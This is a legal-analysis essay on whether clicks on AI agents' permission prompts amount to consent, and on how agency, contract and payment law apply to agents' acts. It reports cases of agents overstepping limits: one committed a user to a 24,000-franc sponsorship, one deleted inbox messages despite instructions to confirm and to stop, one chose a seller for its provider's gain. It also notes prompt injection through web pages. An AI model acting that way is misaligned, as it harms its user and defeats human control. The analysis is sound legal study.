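Karl Llewellyn proposed in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that lawyers stop pretending customers agree to each clause. A customer specifically agrees to the few terms she has bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. She gives "blanket assent" to the form's other terms, provided they aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undercut what she bargained for.

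Section 211(3) of the *Restatement* turns a similar idea into a rule. A term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the party relying on the form has reason to believe that the customer would have refused had she known about the term. Under the official commentary, a party may have reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, or if it defeats the main purpose of the deal. Only a few states have made much use of the rule, mostly in disputes about insurance policies.

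A lawsuit against Disney, described in Cherry's *Abuse of Contract* (2026), shows what the rule could do. A doctor died of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant in Disney Springs, Florida, and her husband sued. Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration because, five years earlier, he had clicked "Agree & Continue" to start a free trial of its streaming service. Disney withdrew the request after a public outcry, so the court never ruled on it. The sign-up screen would probably pass the *Berman* test easily. Disney's argument looks much weaker under § 211(3), because hardly anyone trying out a video service would knowingly give up a jury trial over a death in a restaurant.

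Margaret Jane Radin argues in *Boilerplate* (2013) that someone who doesn't know she is giving up a right has not consented to give it up, whatever she clicked. In her view, courts still speak of consent but have required less and less of it, and now accept a mere chance to find the terms. Lemley reaches much the same conclusion about online terms in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* (2025), arguing that companies have been able to rely on "notice and consent" while consumers got neither.

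Defenders of standard forms have an economic reply. One federal appeals court, quoted by Cherry, reasoned that sellers in a competitive market must offer terms buyers will accept, and that "onerous terms just lead to lower prices". Even if this is true, it doesn't answer Radin, because it is a reason to enforce terms that people haven't consented to. It also applies only where buyers' choices put some pressure on the terms. Whether terms are too unfair to enforce is a separate question from whether anyone agreed to them.

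### Applying the rules to a permission prompt

A permission prompt seems to avoid much of this trouble because it names an act. Llewellyn would call "Buy the three-year plan for €1,200" a bargained term, something the designer agrees to specifically. A card with only this sentence and an "Allow once" button would also satisfy *Berman* more easily than any of ClassPass's screens, since nothing else on the page distracts from the request and the button's label matches the decision.

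The online-terms cases apply directly to the purchase and the sign-up terms, which are contracts. They apply to the deletion only by analogy, because approving a deletion usually doesn't create a new contract.

The analogy fails because the two notices serve different purposes. In *Berman*, the Ninth Circuit set aside whether the women might have known about arbitration in particular and considered whether they had accepted any terms at all. A conspicuous link is enough for that purpose because a user can open it and read the full contract. A request to run a setup script may be just as conspicuous, but it often gives the user nothing further to open.

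The designer's three requests show how much the gap can vary. If the hosting card gives the price and the length of the plan, she has nearly everything she needs. A card for the email may also be enough if it shows the text and the list of recipients. For the deletion, a card with the folder's name and location would meet any court's standard for clear notice, but she still wouldn't know whether the folder holds the only copy of her logo or whether she could get it back. A prompt can therefore meet the legal test for notice but fail the information condition for valid consent.

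"Always allow" is worse in this respect, because she can't tell from a card about one folder which later actions she is approving.

The sign-up cases also concern people who saw one screen, or a few in a row, while a programmer may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon. The two-part test doesn't depend on how many requests came before, but a court could still take repetition into account, because judges consider the context of a transaction as well as the design of the page. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2025 case against the clothing retailer J. Jill in which the judge found the layout adequate, with a blue underlined link directly below the "Place Order" button. The terms still didn't bind the customer, because she had checked out as a guest and had less reason to expect a continuing relationship governed by terms. By similar reasoning, a judge could hold that the fiftieth prompt of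 a session needs more emphasis than the first.

The objective theory may also treat a click late in a session differently depending on who relies on it. The hosting company sees an order and a valid card, and can reasonably infer that somebody wants three years of hosting. A provider that has measured how rarely testers refuse dangerous commands late in a session, as Anthropic has, would find it harder to claim that it took such a click as real agreement. Goldman found that the website cases lacked this kind of evidence.

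Courts make website owners responsible for giving clear notice because, as the Ninth Circuit noted, the owners have complete control over the design. A provider controls the layout of an approval card, but the model may write the description on it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer, but human users often have no such protection. For users who can't read shell commands, the agent's explanation may be the only part of the prompt they can understand.

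Section 211(3) would fit this situation fairly well if courts extended it from standard forms to prompts. Suppose the designer told the agent not to delete anything important, and then approved a "cleanup" that also emptied her archive. Her session record would contain direct evidence that she would have refused had she known about the archive. A court would have to decide whether a provider has "reason to believe" something that only its software has processed. But the provider chose to let the software write the request, and it would be odd if that choice made it less responsible than a company whose staff write its forms.

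### When the prompt misdescribes the action

The discussion so far has assumed that the prompt is accurate, if not always informative. The user has a much stronger case if the prompt is false, and the *Restatement* distinguishes two degrees of falsehood.

Section 163 covers the more serious one. If someone appears to agree because of a misrepresentation about the character or essential terms of a contract, and she had no reasonable opportunity to learn the truth, her conduct doesn't count as assent. Lawyers call this fraud in the inception. An example is a card labelled "Check hosting prices" whose button places the order. Cherry wants to extend this defence to online terms that go far beyond what the customer thought she was signing up for.

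Section 164 covers a user who knows what kind of contract she is making but agrees because of a false statement about it. The contract exists, but she can cancel it if she was justified in relying on the statement and it was either fraudulent or material (likely to influence a reasonable person). This would apply if the card described the three-year plan as refundable when it wasn't. Because a material falsehood is enough even when it is innocent, a court wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can intend to deceive.

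The misleading text may also come from outside the provider's software. An agent reads web pages, emails and files, and their contents can cause it to describe an action wrongly. The user is then just as misinformed, even if the provider made no mistake in its own part of the prompt.

She has a weaker case against an outsider. When a false statement comes from someone who isn't a party to the contract, § 164 protects the other party if it acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the statement, and has given value or materially relied on the deal. A hosting company that has already set up the server could therefore keep its contract even though the card misled her. Whether the agent had authority to place the order is a separate question.

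Many prompts show a plain-language summary together with the command itself, and the two may not match. The provider could argue that the prompt showed the designer the actual command. That argument has some force against an experienced programmer but very little against someone who can't read the command. Such a user had no reasonable opportunity to learn from it what the action was, and the summary was there so that she wouldn't have to try.

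A user who misreads an accurate card has less legal protection than one whom the prompt deceived. The designer who read three years as three months made a unilateral mistake. Under § 153, she could escape the contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously hurt her. The hosting company must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Finally, she must not have taken on the risk of the mistake. Under § 154, a person takes on that risk when she knows that her knowledge is limited but treats it as sufficient, as a habitual clicker does when she approves a command she knows she doesn't understand.

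The deletion needs a different rule because it isn't a contract. Under § 892B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, consent to an otherwise wrongful act is ineffective if the person was substantially mistaken about the nature of the act or the harm to expect, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. Her click wouldn't excuse the loss if the card named an empty folder and the command erased a full one. But her consent would probably stand if the card correctly named the full folder and she misread it without the provider knowing.

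### California's narrower meaning of consent

A design can push a user towards "yes" without saying anything false, for example by making the option to refuse hard to find or slow to use. The *Berman* test covers such designs only when they hide the notice or make it unclear what the click means. The California Consumer Privacy Act goes further. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and to relate to a narrowly defined purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

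Under the state's regulations, the effect of a design matters more than the designer's intention. The regulations also call for symmetry, so that the more protective choice is no harder to make than the less protective one. One of their examples is a request to sell personal information that offers only "Yes" and "Ask me later". The user has no way to refuse and can expect to be asked again.

A click can therefore form a contract without amounting to consent. Massel's dispute went to arbitration because of his tick, but the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether he had agreed to the collection of his biometric information, which he had sued over.

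Where the California rule applies, it would disqualify some approvals that contract law would accept. If an agent's provider wanted to use a customer's files for a new purpose, a prompt with a bright "Allow" button and a refusal option two menus away would be a poor basis for claiming consent, however conspicuous the request. So would a prompt that returned after every refusal until the user gave in. But the rule covers only personal information and only businesses of a certain size or kind. It would not help the designer with the deleted folder or the hosting plan, even if the same card had steered her into approving all three requests.

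## How far a user's authority to an agent reaches

Suppose the designer's agent had her payment details and her instruction to renew the hosting plan, and it bought three years for €1,200 without showing her a card. Because she clicked nothing, whether she owes the money depends on how much authority she gave the agent, not on the rules about buttons and notices. Courts have plenty of law on this, but nearly all of it was made for people acting for other people.

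### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the rules American courts usually start from. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that he wants her to take the action. Wishes he kept to himself therefore don't limit her authority, but a sincere belief isn't enough if it is unreasonable.

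Section 2.02 extends actual authority to acts that the principal only implied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. He probably had authority to do so, because his boss stressed the urgency and named no carrier or price. A spending limit would change the answer. In a similar example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the boss allows up to $100 and the assistant spends $150. If the overspending exceeded his authority, he has to pay the extra $50 himself.

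Apparent authority, under § 2.03, protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did, rather than only to the agent's own assurances.

DeMott, the *Restatement*'s principal drafter, discusses two cases in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that show when a company is bound by a deal it didn't authorise. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man bought scrap railcars by email and paid with a cheque for $115,757 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given the buyer an email address at its domain. The court held that an address alone doesn't suggest that its holder can commit the company, since otherwise a night watchman with an address could sign the same contracts as the president. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's agent hired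 singers for guaranteed fees, as was normal in the trade, although the company had told him to promise only a share of each recital's revenue. The company had to honour the guaranteed fees because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act, which means accepting it afterwards as if it had been authorized from the start. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal must know all the material facts and be specific about what she is accepting. Under § 4.06 of the *Restatement*, a ratification doesn't bind someone who lacked those facts without realizing it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. Courts can sometimes infer that decision from the principal's silence or from her keeping the benefit of the deal.

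The designer's instruction to renew almost certainly authorized another year on her old plan, but it is much more doubtful that it authorized three years on a new one. If she then reads the receipt and starts using the new plan, she has probably ratified the purchase. She doesn't know enough to ratify it if she sees only "hosting renewed" in the agent's summary.

Under the commentary to § 2.02, a principal who knew of similar past acts and did not object gives the agent more reason to think the next one is authorized. A user who knows her agent has made several small purchases she never asked for, and does not object, may therefore be widening its authority.

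### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent must be a person or an organization that can hold rights and owe duties, and must agree to act under the principal's control. DeMott concludes that a program is only its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Desai and Riedl add that agency law relies on lawsuits, lost pay and dismissal to discipline agents, and that these don't work on software because it has nothing to lose.

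Treating a program as an instrument can hurt its user. In DeMott's account, a user whose program malfunctions is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction. A company whose fax machine sends an order twice can't argue that the machine exceeded its authority, though it could at least try that argument if an employee had sent the order twice.

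DeMott wrote in 2006 about programs that traded within limits fixed in their code. An AI agent told to renew some web hosting chooses among products and terms, which is closer to an assistant's work than to a fax machine's. Under the European approach that Rida describes, authority does matter. If the agent exceeded clear instructions and the user isn't bound, any claim shifts to the tool's provider, under its contract or under product liability rules that now cover software. An article in Communications of the ACM goes further and proposes recognizing sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect the people who use or deal with them.

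Courts could provide much of that protection without changing the legal status of software. They could ask what a competent assistant with the same instruction and information would have understood, without having to decide whether a language model believes anything.

The analogy works less well when someone has to pay for a mistake. The human assistant who overspent by $50 owes the $50, but software can't owe anything, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or the provider. The seller also loses a possible claim against the agent, because a human who makes an unauthorized deal can be liable to the other side. This gives sellers a reasonable argument for holding users to somewhat more than agency law would.

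The company that provides an AI agent can be a legal agent, unlike its software. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood warn companies that offer shopping agents to think carefully about taking on this role, because it would bring fiduciary duties, which require putting the customer's interests first.

### What the statutes on automated contracts settle

American legislators dealt with a simpler version of this problem around 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under § 14 (in Massachusetts, the General Court's *Section 14*), two parties' software can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what the programs did. The designer therefore can't escape the hosting contract just because she never saw the order.

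According to the official comment to § 14, the intention behind such a contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this treats the programmer's intention and the user's as more or less the same, and that with an AI agent they may differ. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. It buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Both prices are within her instruction, but choosing the higher one serves the company's purposes rather than hers.

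The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made by software, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when it is. UETA § 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was her act, and the official comment includes acts of her software. In the comment's example, a computer programmed to reorder stock sends a purchase order when the inventory meets certain parameters. The computer follows parameters that someone set, so the example offers little guidance for cases where an agent buys something outside its user's limits.

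Technical records don't fill this gap. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) notes that proof that a linked account placed an order isn't proof that its owner intended it. The more an agent can choose among sellers and products, the harder it is to treat the result as something the user agreed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it.

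UETA § 10 lets an individual avoid the result of an error she makes while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the error, follow the other side's reasonable instructions to return or destroy what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule. It would cover a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on an order page that has no confirmation screen.

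Stern and Greenwood read § 10 more broadly, as letting users reverse their own agent's mistakes, such as an order for 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, if the provider gave them no way to catch the error. The text doesn't really support this, because it covers errors that an individual makes in dealing with *another* person's software. Under the official comment, errors made by the software itself don't qualify.

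In a closer example from the comment, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000. Section 10 helps that buyer only if the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting such changes and the seller failed to follow it. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the buyer's best hope is usually that the seller had reason to know of the error. In Stern and Greenwood's example, a hotel in Paris, France, might have reason to know because the agent that books the room leaves a note saying the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

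They also advise providers to let users review and correct purchases, since a user who had that chance and did nothing has arguably ratified the result. The argument is good if she looked at the purchase but much weaker if the review screen was her fiftieth that day, because ratification requires knowledge and not just a chance to acquire it.

### The sponsorship in Davos

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. Overnight, the agent contacted people involved in the event and bargained with a Swiss businessman. By the time Heyneman woke up, it had committed him to paying 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him from the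 event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

The organizers could argue, by analogy with a human assistant, that the agent had actual authority. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), which Desai and Riedl cite, a Texas federal court held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Express authority includes whatever is proper, usual and necessary to use it, and sponsorship is a fairly usual way to get a place on a conference programme.

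But Heyneman had asked for access and hadn't mentioned spending money. In a similar example from the textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a landowner hires a broker to find a buyer at no less than $150,000. She finds one at $160,000, but her signature on the contract doesn't bind the owner, because he hired her only to find a buyer. Heyneman has a stronger case than the landowner, because he had set no price and the agent committed him to a large one. He would also have been awake within hours, so unless the offer was about to expire, a sensible assistant would have waited and asked him.

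Apparent authority depends on what the businessman saw. If he knew he was dealing with software, he would need some sign from Heyneman himself that it could commit money. Connecting an agent to an email account seems about as weak a sign as the address in *CSX*. If the messages read as though Heyneman had written them, the businessman has a better argument, because people can normally assume that a message from someone's personal account is from that person. A user whose agent doesn't disclose that it is software may therefore find it harder to escape the agent's promises. Any limits Heyneman had given only to the agent wouldn't help him, just as the secret limit didn't help the record company in *Kidd*. Still, a reasonable businessman might want a signature before counting on 24,000 francs from a stranger who had contacted him overnight.

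The starting point would probably be similar if Swiss law governed the deal. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a statement of cross-border commercial principles, has the same rule that an agent's unauthorized acts don't bind the principal unless there was apparent authority.

Heyneman's later payment probably didn't ratify the sponsorship. He knew about the sponsorship by then, which met the knowledge requirement, but he had refused to pay for it. He paid only about a seventh of the price, for attendance. DeMott explains that most legal systems don't let a principal ratify only the parts of a deal he likes, because the other side would then be bound by terms it never accepted. The payment looks more like a new, smaller contract.

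Courts want clearer evidence of ratification than the organizers could offer. The organizers could argue that he kept a benefit of the agent's work by attending, and that "I can't pay" sounds more like a debtor's excuse than a denial that he owed anything. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), which DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled his client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The court declined to hold, without more facts, that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so.

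Ratification also faces a technical obstacle, because it normally applies only to the acts of someone who was an agent or claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about an unlawful advertising text, in which the court held that companies couldn't ratify the act of a sender who neither was an agent nor claimed to be one. A court would have to extend the rule to cover software, which seems a small step when the software writes in the user's name.

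So Heyneman probably never owed the 24,000 francs, although he might have if the messages had looked like his own. The law of authority may have made little practical difference to him anyway, because the organizers could keep him out of the event without suing.

### Who controlled the means

Yao also thinks a general request for access shouldn't authorize a five-figure commitment, but bases this on tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm). Yao's framework separates three ways of working with AI. When the AI is a pure tool, the user directs each step. In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal or plan and the other carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something that no longer serves any goal the user set.

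Yao would have courts classify the particular step that caused the harm, using the log of the session to answer four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act, as ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the act within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions granted?
4. Did it cross a high-risk line without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible, affected other people or had legal consequences?

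In the Davos case, Heyneman set the goal and the sponsorship was a way to reach it, so Yao treats the case as collaborative planning in which the agent chose an unauthorized means. Under the legal model of the independent contractor, someone who hires a contractor for a result, without controlling how the contractor works, generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. By analogy, Heyneman shouldn't automatically bear the consequences of a method he neither controlled nor knowingly approved. The developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it let the agent negotiate payments without spending caps or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts or payments could share the blame.

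This is a sensible way to divide a loss, but it doesn't settle whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money. The contractor rule is about harm, and independent contractors can still have authority to make contracts for their clients, as lawyers often do. A court would first have to apply the rules on authority to decide whether there was a contract, and only then decide who should compensate whom.

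Yao's treatment of drift is more controversial. Yao borrows from cases about employees who go on a "frolic", a departure from their work so complete that the employer is no longer liable for what they do. On this view, liability for a drifting agent shifts from the user to the developer. DeMott rejects this comparison for malfunctioning programs, because a program is a tool, not an employee. A recent California statute, AB 316, doesn't clearly help the user either. As Yao describes it, the statute stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. This removes one defence for developers, but it may also prevent a user from pleading that her agent acted on its own.

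The most useful part of the framework may be its reliance on logs. An AI agent's user has usually typed her instructions, whereas disputes about human agents often depend on two people's memories of a conversation. But the company she is suing may have the log, so Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them.

### An agent told to confirm before acting

Heyneman's instruction needed interpreting, but in another incident the user had stated her limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

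This would be an easy case if the assistant were human. Under § 8.09 of the *Restatement*, an agent must stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions. An agent told to confirm before deleting has no implied authority to delete without confirming. When the researcher told the agent to stop, she also revoked any authority it had left. Under § 3.10, a principal can do this at any time by giving notice.

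Her words limited what the agent was authorized to do, but like any instruction in a prompt, they didn't change what the software let it do. The paper adds that once the agent is running, a person may intervene too late.

Deleting without confirmation could count as an unauthorized means under Yao's questions if it served a clean-up the user had asked for. After she told the agent to stop, it is hard to see which of her goals further deletion could serve.

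The researcher has a better argument about authority than Heyneman, but it may help her less. He could use his against a businessman who wanted money, whereas she has lost messages and no outsider is trying to enforce a contract against her. The email service could say that it carried out commands from software she had connected to her account. Under § 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, so the service may go on treating the commands as hers until she disconnects the account. Her remaining claim would be against whoever supplied the agent, and it could be difficult if volunteers wrote the software and gave it away.

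### Acts that need specific permission

For some serious acts, such as acting despite a conflict of interest, the law won't infer permission from general words. Under § 8.06 of the *Restatement*, a principal can consent to her agent's disloyalty, but only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and deals fairly with her. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. If the provider in the $450 example were a legal agent, a line in its terms about "working with partners" would hardly be enough.

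Powers of attorney, the documents with which people authorize others to manage their affairs, follow a similar rule. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law that many states have adopted. Under § 201, the document must expressly authorize an agent before she can make a gift, create or change a trust, change who inherits an account or delegate her authority. Wording that lets her do everything the principal could do isn't enough. These acts can give away the principal's property or upset his plans for it after his death. The Act's standard form has a warning above the list of these powers and requires the principal to initial each one he wants to grant.

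The Act doesn't apply to the designer's settings, because she hasn't signed a power of attorney. But if a court reasoned the same way, "Allow all actions" wouldn't cover permanently deleting her archive or sending a client's files to a stranger. The *Restatement*'s commentary on § 2.02 supports a similar reading for agents in general, since it treats serious consequences for the principal as a reason to doubt that a loosely worded instruction covered the act.

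An express-grant rule protects people only if they notice what they are granting. Someone can satisfy the rule by initialing every line of a form without reading it, much as a user can click through prompts out of habit.

European payment law requires even more specific permission. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards, a customer who pays online must generally confirm her identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. The bank must show her the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

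This works poorly when an agent shops around. When the designer asks for hosting, neither she nor the agent knows which company will be paid or how much, so she can't authenticate the payment in advance. She has to do it at checkout unless an exception applies. Banks can skip the check for small purchases, for payees she has listed as trusted, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. Payments that a seller collects under an earlier mandate also follow different rules. So her old plan could renew without her confirmation, while a €1,200 plan from a new company would normally need it. But if she has given the agent her password and access to the messages containing her codes, passing the bank's check may show only that the agent has them.

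Rida describes how the EU's digital identity wallet could authorize purchases in advance. The wallet could hold a statement that one party may spend up to €100 on another's behalf, and a seller could verify it online. The payment itself would still require strong authentication. Letting the seller see the limit would avoid the problem in *Kidd*, where the record company lost because its restriction was secret. A hosting company that could check a €100 cap couldn't reasonably believe that a €1,200 order was authorized.

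### Payments by someone the user let in

American payment law gives much less protection to a person who shares access and sets a limit. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It usually caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer at $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, and at $500 if she takes longer. Her loss can exceed these caps if she ignores her statements. A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone else started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

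An important exception covers anyone the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access. If she lends her debit card to a relative to buy $50 of groceries and the relative spends $500, the whole $500 counts as authorized. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable for what the relative spends until she tells the bank, not just the relative, that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

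How this applies to an AI agent is unsettled. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so software doesn't qualify. A bank could argue that the consumer gave access to the agent's provider, which is an organization, so she is liable for everything the agent spends. Or it could argue that the agent is her tool, so she started the transfer herself and it can't be unauthorized. Under either argument she bears the loss, even if she had told the agent to spend no more than $50.

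Her best reply to the first argument is that she never gave the agent general access. This would be more convincing if the bank or card company had issued the agent a separate credential with a spending cap, because she could then say she had handed over only that credential. A cap that the bank enforces would also stop most of these payments before they led to a dispute.

The consumer would have a stronger case if a criminal had hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that made it send money to the criminal's account. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized when the person who started it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The consumer could argue that the criminal started the transfer and that she never gave the criminal access. The bank would answer that the criminal never obtained her credentials, and that the transfer came from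 software she had deliberately connected.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Use counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority, so the agency rules apply again. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap didn't apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily allowed the associate to use the card.

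The designer may have even less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A consumer whose account is covered might switch off the agent in the provider's app and assume that this withdraws its permission to pay. If the agent still has her card details and makes another purchase, the bank can point to the notice rule, because nobody told it that she had withdrawn permission.

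## Approvals given under pressure or without a real alternative

An agent is moving a designer's archive to a new storage service. Halfway through, it stops and asks for full access to her email. It has been deleting the old copies as it goes, and she can't use the archive until the move is finished. A client needs files from it by Friday. She reads the request, understands how much access it would give, and would rather say no, but she clicks "Allow". Since she knew what she was approving, any objection to her approval has to be about the pressure she was under or the alternatives she had.

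Contract law deals with agreements made under pressure or without a real alternative mainly through the doctrine of duress, which depends on how the other side obtained the agreement. European data protection law is stricter because it also considers whether the person could have refused without being disadvantaged.

### What counts as duress

Under § 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, someone can cancel a contract if the other party's improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. According to the official comments, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses*, conduct can imply a threat, and the threat only has to contribute substantially to the decision. The test is the threat's effect on the actual person, so a timid person can cancel because of a threat that a braver one would have ignored.

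An alternative defeats a claim of duress only if it is practical. A right to sue is usually enough, unless a court couldn't help in time. Being able to buy the same goods elsewhere is normally enough too. Putting up with a minor annoyance can also be a reasonable alternative, so a user who clicks "Allow" only because a prompt keeps coming back probably can't plead duress.

Under § 176, it is improper to threaten a crime or tort, a criminal prosecution, a lawsuit in bad faith, or a breach of the duty of good faith under an existing contract, even if the resulting deal is fair. Other threats are improper only if the deal is unfair and another condition is met. The threatened act would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the person making the threat, earlier unfair dealing made the threat more effective, or the threat is otherwise a use of power "for illegitimate ends".

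An ordinary refusal to do business is not improper, since every offer implies that there will be no deal unless the other side accepts. The *Restatement* compares two sellers who demand far more than the usual price. One first misleads a regular customer into expecting the usual price until it is too late to buy elsewhere. The other misleads no one, but discovers that the customer is desperate and that supplies are short. Only the first seller has made an improper threat, although the customer has equally little choice in both cases.

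The legal scholar Elhauge fairly criticizes "improper" and "bad faith" as conclusory labels, since they state a result without showing how to reach it. Decided cases are a better guide.

### Two companies with nowhere else to go

Loral Corporation had a $6 million contract to build radar sets for the US Navy, and Austin Instrument supplied 23 of the precision gear parts. When Loral won a second Navy contract in 1966, it offered Austin only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the existing contract, and then did, demanding that Loral order all 40 parts for the new contract from Austin and pay more for the parts under the existing one, including those already delivered. Loral contacted all ten manufacturers on its approved list, but none could start before October, and Loral needed parts for radar sets due in September. Loral gave in, and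 after the last delivery it demanded the price increases back, about $22,250 in total.

The New York Court of Appeals, voting four to three in *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971), called Loral's situation a classic case of duress. A threat to break a contract wasn't enough by itself. Loral also had to show that it couldn't get the parts elsewhere and that suing for breach would have been an inadequate remedy. The majority found that it had shown both, since late delivery could have made it liable for damages and lost it the contract and future Navy business. The dissenters would have left the matter to the lower courts, partly because a trade registry listed many suppliers that Loral never approached. The majority thought it unreasonable to expect Loral to buy military parts from companies it didn't know.

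Times Travel, a travel agency in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline with direct flights between Britain and Pakistan. Several agencies claimed the airline owed them commission. In September 2012, the airline gave Times Travel notice that it was ending their contract, and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. It offered a new contract that required the agency to give up its claims to past commission. A director had asked to take a draft away and get legal advice, but the airline had refused. The agency would soon have gone out of business without the new contract, so it signed.

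The agency later tried to cancel the new contract and lost, although nobody disputed that it had had no reasonable alternative to accepting it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), all five judges held that the airline's pressure was not illegitimate, the English term for improper. The airline had a right to end the contract on a month's notice and to cut the allocation. According to the trial judge, it owed the largest part of the disputed commission but genuinely believed that it didn't.

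A threat to do something lawful can amount to duress in England, but this is rare between businesses. Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, found that English courts had accepted this kind of duress in two situations. In the first, somebody uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In the second, somebody facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into giving it up. For example, shipowners who had broken a contract to carry scrap metal to China promised their customers a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customers didn't look for another ship. Once it was too late to find one, the owners would supply the substitute only if the customers waived their claims.

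Lord Hodge thought the airline had merely used its monopoly. This wasn't enough, because English law has no general doctrine of unequal bargaining power or general duty of good faith in contracting. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but would have allowed more claims. In his view, a demand for a waiver is illegitimate if the party making it has deliberately made the other side more vulnerable and doesn't genuinely believe it has a defence.

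Austin threatened to break its contract, while the airline threatened only what its contract allowed. An American court might have looked beyond whether the contract allowed the threat. In a *Restatement* illustration, an employer threatens to dismiss an employee unless she gives up a legal claim against him. He may dismiss her at any time without breaking the contract, but the threat breaches his duty of good faith, and she can cancel the release. Times Travel was in much the same position as the employee. Lord Hodge expected countries with a general duty of good faith, such as the United States, to be more open to these claims.

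American courts still require wrongdoing to find duress. In *Cabot Corporation v. AVX Corporation* (2007), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a large company's duress claim over a supply contract because the company, which had negotiated with the help of skilled lawyers, couldn't show that the supplier had acted wrongfully.

Undue influence, a doctrine related to duress, covers some lawful pressure on individuals. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher had gone 40 hours without sleep after an arrest when two school officials came to his apartment. They told him to resign at once and said there was no time to consult a lawyer. The California court found no duress, because the officials were entitled to start dismissal proceedings, but it held that the facts he alleged could amount to undue influence. A prompt with a countdown, shown to an exhausted user, is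 loosely similar. However, the teacher also said he had trusted the officials to act in his interests, and a user may not have that relationship with a provider.

### Worse off than what?

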